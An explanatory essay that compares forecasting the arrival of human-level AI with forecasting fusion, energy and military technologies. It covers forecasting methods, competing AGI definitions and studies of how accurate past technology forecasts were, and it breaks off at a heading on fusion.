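# Forecasting human-level AI compared with forecasting other technologies

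## The question and the parts of a technology forecast

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the cognitive work people do about as well as they can. It is more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though forecasters disagree about what would qualify. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to predict when it will arrive, mostly with methods also used to forecast power plants, spacecraft and computer chips. Is this the same kind of task as predicting when a fusion plant will be built, or does forecasting a mind require a different method?

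Technology forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War, according to the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. Much of the early work came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the Air Force. There, Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, put fusion and machine intelligence through the same procedure. A panel on scientific breakthroughs dated controlled thermonuclear power, and a panel on automation dated a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The middle answer for fusion was 1986, with half the panel between 1980 and 2000. For the machine it was 1990, with half the panel between 1984 and 2000. So the experts agreed with one another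 slightly better about the clever machine than about the power plant. Both years came and went without either, which says something about how much agreement among experts is worth. (The same study did better elsewhere: Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts oral contraceptives and artificial organs among its hits.)

By December 2026, the machine half of that exercise had become a near-term question. AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, above all in software. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this kind of coding had progressed faster than they had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts with the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that by mid-2028 an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group calls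 this coding-only milestone the Automated Coder. Three months earlier, he had put it in late 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that AI experts had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it by more.

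### Timelines and median years

AI researchers call a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive a "timeline". A timeline spreads probability over many years, so its most likely year can differ from the year by which arrival has even odds, though it is easily mistaken for a single date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with a year in its title. Seven months later, they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that the years by which they gave even odds were somewhat later.

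Take an invented forecaster who holds the following view at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that human-level AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% |
| 2028 | 12% |
| 2029 | 22% |
| 2030 | 31% |
| 2033 | 50% |
| 2040 | 71% |
| 2060 | 86% |

The figures are cumulative, so they can only rise. The chance of arrival within a given year is that year's figure minus the previous year's: 10 points for 2029, 9 for 2030, about 6 a year up to 2033, then 3 a year up to 2040. The most likely single year is 2029. The median year, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, is 2033. There is no average year, because some of the remaining 14% is the chance that the event never happens.

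When a forecast has a long tail like this, a predicted date that keeps receding is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks, for fusion as much as for AI. Suppose 2030 ends, human-level AI has not arrived, and our forecaster has learned nothing else. The 31 percentage points she gave to the years up to 2030 are gone, and 69 remain. Half of 69 is 34.5, so the new median is where the old curve reaches 65.5%, which is early in 2039. Her median is now about five years later than it was four years ago, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

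Surveys involve both disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty. Gordon and Helmer asked each panellist to divide probability among periods of time, worked out the year at which that person's total reached 50%, and reported the median and quartiles of those years across the panel. Their range of 1980 to 2000 for fusion therefore describes only the disagreement. To measure individual uncertainty, they also asked for the year by which each panellist felt 90% confident, which was typically about 1.8 times as far off as the 50% year. The 50% year for fusion was 22 years away in 1964, so by that ratio fusion would become 90% likely only after about 40 years.

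The usual standard for judging such a curve is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred questions and about seventy of the events occur, she is well calibrated at that level. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. For human-level AI there will be one outcome at most, and it will come too late for the forecast to be useful. Forecasters can demonstrate their skill on nearer questions, but those who forecast well two years ahead may not do so twenty years ahead.

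### The standard methods

The National Academies sort forecasting methods into judgment, extrapolation, models, and scenarios. Forecasters use scenarios mainly to explore possible consequences, and the other three to estimate dates. The National Academies place analogy under extrapolation, but it helps to treat it as a separate method.

Expert elicitation means asking people who know the field. Its best-known form is the Delphi method. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three features: the experts answer anonymously, they see a summary of the group's answers before each new round, and the result is a statistic such as the median. Opinions usually converge over the rounds, but not necessarily on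 the truth. RAND developed the method, but it later published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster extends a measured series into the future. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady growth in what computer chips can do. The National Academies warn that the forces behind the trend have to persist. For AI, forecasters favour the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given success rate. Small differences in the fitted growth rate compound quickly. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 20-fold under the older estimate and 64-fold under the newer one.

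Forecasting by analogy uses the outcomes of similar past cases to predict the outcome of a new one. The National Academies recommend a structured version from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. Several experts list similar cases and rate how similar each is to the new one. An administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. When a forecaster uses the frequency of an outcome across a whole set of cases, that set is called the reference class.

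A model of inputs estimates what the technology needs and when the supply will be available. The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would produce an Automated Coder, and projects when companies will have it. The first estimate is the difficult one, and it depends on expert judgment even though it looks like a calculation. The group originally based it on the time horizon, but Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In April, Kokotajlo cut his own figure for the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one because a new AI model had impressed him.

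By August the group had turned to a different anchor, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at the companies building it. They extrapolate the amount by which this factor exceeds 1. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the excess would be 0.5. Doubling the excess once would bring the speed-up to 2 times, and doubling it again would bring it to 3. The forecast date is when uplift reaches the level that an Automated Coder would provide. The group's model of inputs therefore relies partly on an extrapolated trend, so the four methods are less separate in practice than in a textbook.

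Forecasters also distinguish the outside view, which starts from the record of similar cases, from the inside view, which works from the details of the case at hand. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, considered the typical outside-view argument that if people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, perhaps today's forecasters should move their dates later. Todd's tally supports moving them earlier, since most of the forecasters he scored had expected slower progress than occurred. The direction of the correction therefore depends on whether forecasters use the long record or the recent one.

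### Three things "different" can mean

Someone who says that AI is different may mean that the usual forecasting methods do not apply to it. Perhaps no past technology is enough like a mind to serve as an analogy, and no measurable trend tracks what AI still lacks. A date from those methods would then carry no information, and a justified forecast would spread its probability almost evenly across many decades. This is a strong claim because it requires every method to fail, including simply asking people who build the systems.

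A milder claim is that the methods apply to AI but work less well. A forecaster who accepts this keeps the same methods and gives a wider range of dates. But distant technologies of every kind are hard to date. Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half of their panels' answers covered a range about as wide as the distance to the event, so an event with a median estimate of 36 years away had quartiles at roughly 24 and 60 years. To show that AI is harder to forecast in its own right, one would have to show larger errors at the same distance. A forecast with a wide range can still be useful. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, offers a better standard, judging a forecast by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

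The claim may instead be that the methods apply once the forecaster adds a step. For instance, if AI speeds up AI research, a model of inputs such as chips and spending must include that feedback. Without it, the forecast date may be years too late, even if the data on those inputs is good.

These claims call for different responses, so listing the ways minds differ from power plants settles little. A feature of human-level AI should count towards making it a distinct class of forecasting task, one that needs its own methods or standards of evidence, only if other technologies lack that feature and it changes what a forecaster should do. Each condition rules out a good deal. Human-level AI will arrive only once, so nobody can check calibration on it directly. This does change what a forecaster should do, but the first commercial fusion plant will also arrive only once. A machine might be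 conscious, unlike a solar panel, but if the forecast is about the work a machine can do, its consciousness changes neither the trend lines nor the questions to put to experts.

The difference between forecasting human-level AI and forecasting other technologies more likely lies in the target. An engineer can recognise a fusion plant by the power it delivers, but the 1964 panel agreed closely on a date for an intelligent machine only after Gordon and Helmer had rewritten the question twice. They first asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". When they asked instead about an IQ score above 150, the median answer was 1995 and the upper quartile was 2025. They then specified that "comprehending" the test meant only being able to answer its printed questions, and the figures fell to 1990 and 2000. The final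 question described a much smaller achievement than the first, but the wording may not explain the whole shift, because the panel's membership had changed between rounds and its members had seen one another's answers.

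## What counts as the arrival of human-level AI

Fusion researchers measure success by gain, which is the energy the fusion reactions release divided by the energy that went into heating the fuel. In December 2022, physicists at the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules back, a gain of about 1.5. Anyone who had forecast when gain would exceed 1 could then check the forecast against that date. Quantum computing has similar milestones, such as running a set number of error-corrected qubits (units of quantum information, each built from many fragile physical qubits) below a set error rate. For solar power, a forecaster can name a price per watt of panel capacity and check it against actual prices.

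People can still dispute a measurable threshold. The lasers in the California fusion experiment drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about 2 megajoules to the fuel, so the facility as a whole used far more energy than the reaction released. People disagreed about whether to compare the reaction's output with the laser energy or the grid energy, but they could calculate both ratios. Human-level AI has no agreed ratio, so forecasters describe it in words.

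### The targets in their exact terms

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects eight definitions, ranging from AI that does most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The best-known forecasts use only a few of them.

AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers to forecast two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when machines could completely take over every occupation, whether or not employers let them. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that met the first definition should also meet the second, yet respondents expect FAOL decades later than HLMI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and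 Bostrom, 2016) uses the term HLMI differently, for a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, a definition that is much easier to meet.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, with human performance fixed at its 2025 level. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work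 tasks. This version is stricter about skill but looser about breadth.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, breaks the target into tests. For the easier of its two questions, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four, and a single system must pass them all:

- a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
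- at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns;
- a score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The full text of the harder question is in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the prediction market Manifold. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try their best to identify the machine. It must also assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, average 90% on a large collection of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% on every exam subject. That condition was no longer in the text recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus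 Question* in February 2026, so Metaculus estimates from different years may not be based on the same criteria. In October 2025, the combined estimate was October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one.

The Automated Coder is a different sort of target because it depends on whether a company would prefer its AIs or its software engineers. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to infer which it would have chosen. For AGI in the broader sense, Kokotajlo and colleagues use Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

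| Target | What the AI must do | Human standard | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than the workers |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Metaculus, easier | Four tests, one of them a video game | Human judges and set scores | None |
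| Metaculus, harder | Four tests, one of them physical | Human judges and set scores | None |
| Automated Coder | Software engineering at an AI company | The company's own engineers | None stated |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | None stated |

Details of the definition can change the date at which human-level AI counts as having arrived. A system that could do everything, but at twice a worker's wage, could meet LEAP's definition but not HLMI's. If its developer kept a system in-house, it would not meet LEAP's definition, however capable it was.

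### A human yardstick and uneven abilities

Forecasters of human-level AI have to choose which people and which tasks to compare, because cognitive work cannot be summarised in physical quantities. A human benchmark does not always cause this problem. An artificial heart is also designed to match a human one, but a heart's job can be described largely by physical quantities such as litres of blood per minute.

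No person meets LEAP's definition, because even an outstanding tax lawyer is not also better than nine in ten translators and actuaries. "Human-level" here describes the abilities of a skilled workforce more than those of a single mind. The fixed 2025 baseline also matters because professionals may get better at their jobs by using AI, and without it their improvement would raise the standard that AI had to meet.

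AI also acquires different abilities at different times. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI overtakes the professionals in five of ten occupations by 2029, in nine by 2039 and in all ten by 2052. Two forecasters who agreed on this timeline would still date human-level AI 23 years apart if one meant "half of occupations" and the other meant "every occupation", because the second definition depends entirely on the slowest case.

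People are not good at guessing which case that will be. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked out the Turing test as the hardest of the four tests in Metaculus's easier question, since it was the only one with an opponent. By February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted it among three that AI had already passed. Only the Atari game, which dates from 1984, was left. (His tally credits three different models, though, and the question requires one system to do everything.)

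*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to summarize this uneven profile in a single number. It scores AI on ten cognitive domains drawn from a psychological theory of human abilities, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. This score is about the closest thing AI has to a gain ratio. But if the domains are weighted equally, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, even though many jobs depend on remembering what happened the week before.

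### Tests that lost their standing

People often stop regarding a test as a measure of intelligence once a machine passes it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, and skill at chess no longer seemed like evidence of a mind. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge wanted a test that no program could pass using statistics from large bodies of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistics proved far more successful than anticipated.

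The Turing test lasted longer as a standard for human-level AI. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people, according to Erika Johnson's report for the university. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) accepts that language models have passed the test by many measures but questions whether this makes them intelligent. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a replacement, the "Turing-AGI Test".

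Prejudice may explain why people stop accepting a test once a machine passes it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, describe hypotheses that are scaled back after each new success as a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Another explanation is that each test was meant to indicate some wider competence, and machines passed without it. That was plainly true of Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but it is harder to argue about models that pass tests in dozens of fields.

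A forecaster who predicted in 2015 that a machine would pass the Turing test within ten years was right about the test, but most readers who took this as a prediction of human-level AI would say that it has not come true.

A forecaster can guard against this by committing to a standard in advance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, did so with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They chose ten very different tasks and, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

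### Consciousness and understanding

The targets in the table concern what a machine can do and, in some cases, what it costs. None mentions consciousness or understanding. The closest to an exception is Metaculus's requirement that the system be "unified", which rules out simply joining together a set of specialised programs, but Metaculus explains that this is not meant as an extra test of introspection.

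Philosophers have reasons to think that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin raises an old counterexample, a gigantic look-up table containing a suitable reply to anything a person could type. Its answers would be excellent even though nothing in it was thinking. If he is right, a machine could meet a behavioural definition of human-level AI without being intelligent. But a forecast about the work AI can do would still have come true, because the look-up table could do tasks such as preparing tax returns.

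Understanding may still affect when human-level AI arrives. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld judgement while the models tended to answer with confidence. If differences of this kind make models fail on unfamiliar cases, models will keep falling short of a standard like LEAP's until developers find a remedy. That would give a forecaster reason to predict a later date without changing the definition of human-level AI.

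### The dispute over whether it already exists

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that human-level AI had already arrived. According to Johnson, they first said that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design, or superiority to people. They then considered increasingly demanding levels of evidence and judged that leading models had reached the first two: ordinary conversation, and expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The next level was revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans make either. They conceded that there was no "bright line" test, but argued that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

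Several critics thought that the argument changed subject. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that it shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and objects more fundamentally to the question itself. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the four authors start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They later dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans, although they started from human abilities themselves.

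Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI has historically meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high benchmark scores do not establish. Some of their evidence now looks weaker. They discounted AI's solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems were merely obscure. In September, the AGI Society reports, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to OpenAI, one of its unreleased models generated the proof, and another model formalised and verified it. Their point that AI's abilities are uneven has held up better. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company released that month, which range from 97.6% on the top tier of a research mathematics benchmark to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

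Astra's release revived the claim that AGI had arrived, this time from company heads. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, stated that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society observes that neither gave a definition or a test. Brockman did not commit to a date either. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people to look back in a couple of years and place the creation of AGI at "about this time".

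Much of the excitement concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules an AI must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling the result impressive but its robustness unknown.

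The two sides disagree about some facts, mainly how reliable the models are outside tests. But even if they settled those, they could still disagree about AGI, because Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, while LEAP's definition compares it with the best tenth of every desk profession. So the median year of 2050 that LEAP's experts gave about three months after the *Nature* article does not necessarily contradict it.

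### Letting a panel decide

LEAP relies on a vote because no instrument can detect AGI. Its panellists estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists under the definition above. They then give the year in which they expect this to happen, if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Metaculus has a similar fallback for its harder question, a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

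A vote settles the question even when the wording is ambiguous, but it also makes the forecast partly about the voters' opinions. A panellist who expects capable machines by 2035 but thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it should forecast a later year. The Forecasting Research Institute planned LEAP as a three-year survey, so anyone voting in 2050 would belong to a different panel, perhaps with different standards.

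LEAP's first survey, in 2025, had a problem with a related question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each as the best match for reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute initially presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that 23% will choose "rapid" answers 23, although she sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote. Another thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody does. He might answer 60, the average, or 100, the more likely result, so readers cannot work out his probability from the answer alone.

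The critics also objected that panellists who expected less progress than the slowest scenario had nothing lower to choose. Even that scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. One of the institute's researchers replied that the slow scenario would still be the "best match" for a slower world, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. But the institute accepted the point about probabilities, and by December 2025 it had reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion by asking for the probability that the vote will pass a fixed threshold.

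### Vague targets in other fields

Other technologies have loosely defined targets too. Inventors have been flying cars with folding or detachable wings since at least the 1940s, so whether the flying car has arrived depends on whether the term means a machine or a way of getting to work. Similarly, no one can name the year in which weather forecasts became reliable. Meteorologists instead track accuracy, for instance by measuring how many days ahead a forecast still beats the seasonal average.

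AI forecasters can do the same. LEAP also asked when an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's time horizon. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. No vote is needed to settle the question, because METR runs the tests and publishes the results. Forecasters also get feedback quickly. The experts' median forecast for the longest such horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

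The precise question is also much narrower. The same experts put AGI about twenty years after the eight-hour milestone, so they evidently think an AI that reaches the milestone will still lack most of what matters. Fusion forecasters face the same trade-off between precision and scope, because a laser shot with a gain above 1 is far from a power station, but physicists can estimate how far. The California facility would have had to release nearly 100 times as much energy as it did to match what its lasers drew from the grid, and more again to cover the losses in turning heat into electricity. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks, because nobody knows which further abilities it needs or how to add them up.

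## How accurate forecasts of other technologies have been

To judge whether human-level AI is unusually hard to forecast, we need to know how far off forecasts of other technologies usually are over the same time span. Several researchers have checked old forecasts against what happened. The overall share of long-range forecasts they counted as successful ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of that difference comes from how they defined success.

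Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made over those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to prefer a target like HLMI to a definition of AGI that depends on how much AI changes society.

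Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright accepted the forecasts with an average rating of "Okay" or better, which were about 45% of the total. The experts gave high ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and home reception of satellite broadcasts, and very low ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

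Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were, and they never gave a probability for each item. Muehlhauser estimates their confidence from a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than those, each had a probability above 83%, so at least 83 of the 100 should have come true. In that case, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

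About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright argues that this is because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so these forecasts would be correct as long as that trend continued.

### Scoring a date

Albright's judges assessed whether a predicted innovation had arrived by 2000. Forecasts of human-level AI usually name a year, so scoring them requires deciding how large an error to allow. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) allowed an error in either direction of 30% of the time between the forecast and the year it named. Mullins, a member of that team, applied the same rule to a new sample in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study for Open Philanthropy.

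Mullins allowed each forecast a margin of error equal to 30% of its length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, and one made in 1990 for 2020 succeeds if it happens between 2011 and 2029. An event that happens too early or too late counts as a failure. If a forecaster gave a range of years, Mullins used that range instead.

Mullins extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Eight were too vague to use. The researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of the rest. They removed 12 that had extreme errors, leaving 423 for the statistical analysis. The success rate for technology forecasts was 37%.

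To judge whether that result was good, Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed. The calculation assumes that the event is equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span, which is the sum of the longest forecast (36 years) and the largest remaining error (23 years). The window for a forecast of *t* years is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so a random guess has a (1 + 0.6*t*)/59 chance of success. Averaged over forecasts of 1 to 36 years, this chance is 21%.

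The same formula undermines Mullins's conclusion that no time frame was more accurate than another. Success rates were similar, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 37% for longer ones. But the window widens as the forecast lengthens, so a guess succeeds 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. If the forecasts beyond twenty years were spread evenly up to 36 years, an average guess would succeed about 31% of the time. The forecasters' lead over guessing therefore shrank from about 22 percentage points for ten-year forecasts to about 6 for those beyond twenty years.

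### Why military forecasts scored so much better

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a far more cheerful result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s writing about land warfare, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to mark them from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average was 0.76. They contrast this with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of 11 years or more. (Shorter forecasts in that study had succeeded 38–39% of the time.)

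Kott and Perconti also scored forecasts far more generously. A forecast got full marks if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified the system, put it on sale, or fielded it even as an experiment, no matter how early this happened. A device predicted in 1996 for 2020 that appeared in 2001 would count as a complete success, but under the 30% rule it would have arrived more than a decade too early. They also left out vague statements, and they concede that they did not count technologies that arrived without any of the forecasters having predicted them.

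| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, 10 years or more ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
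| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, made in the 1990s for 2020 | System exists by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

Fye and Mullins used the same scoring rule and got very different results, so the choice of documents evidently matters too.

Computing is the only area where several of these studies agree that forecasts were more accurate. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems had an average accuracy score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they found nothing in their data to explain why.

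Forecasts of human-level AI may not share the good record of other computing forecasts. In 1967 anyone could see that calculation was getting cheaper, and cheap calculation was nearly enough to put computers in every business. Forecasters could not use the same trend to predict when Gordon and Helmer's machine with an IQ above 150 would arrive, because nobody knew how much calculation it would need.

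### Experts against trend lines

In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 49% of the time and forecasts from expert panels 17%, compared with 21% for a random guess. Because 17% was not significantly lower than 21%, Mullins concluded that every method beats guessing, but the lack of a significant difference means only that the expert panels may have been no worse than chance.

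The comparison between methods is also less reliable than it appears. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single document, Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report. The trend forecasts came from three documents, one of which, a United Nations projection of urban and rural population, supplied 17 of the 38 successes. Population changes slowly, so its forecasters had an easier job than a panel trying to predict when scientific breakthroughs would happen.

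Some of the scoring was also odd. The 1964 panel predicted a lightweight, rocket-type infantry weapon for 1984. Mullins's researchers matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and recorded an error of 42 years, although they later removed this forecast as an outlier. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting timing, but experts predicted the most events that eventually happened. They inferred that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are better at predicting when.

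Both studies also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. However, Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which was 236 of the 423. The average therefore leaves out predicted breakthroughs that never arrived, which are very optimistic forecasts. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had a date to compare. Those 19 events came about six years sooner than predicted, so the panel looks pessimistic, even though most of what it predicted had not happened.

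Comparing expert and statistical forecasts is fairer when both methods are applied to the same question. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) did this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' earlier estimates of future costs, generated statistical forecasts from similar starting dates, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The statistical models extrapolated past cost declines, either over time (Moore's law) or with cumulative production (Wright's law).

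CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre involved in the work, reports that models forecast the costs of six technologies better than experts did. The models' 90% ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both experts and models overestimated costs for five of the six. The researchers warn against generalising because the technologies were few and related, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

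Experts' forecast ranges can be badly wrong, as they were for wind power. In 2015 Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, asked wind specialists for a low-cost estimate that they gave only a 10% chance. By 2019–20 actual costs were below it. Forecasts for electric truck batteries were even further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that 1,100 expert forecasts, taken together, pointed to pack prices of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but prices reached that level in 2024.

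Forecasts may be more accurate if experts rate a technology's characteristics instead of estimating its future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. An analyst then looks up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar and onshore wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. The method only works if there are enough comparable technologies.

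### Fusion

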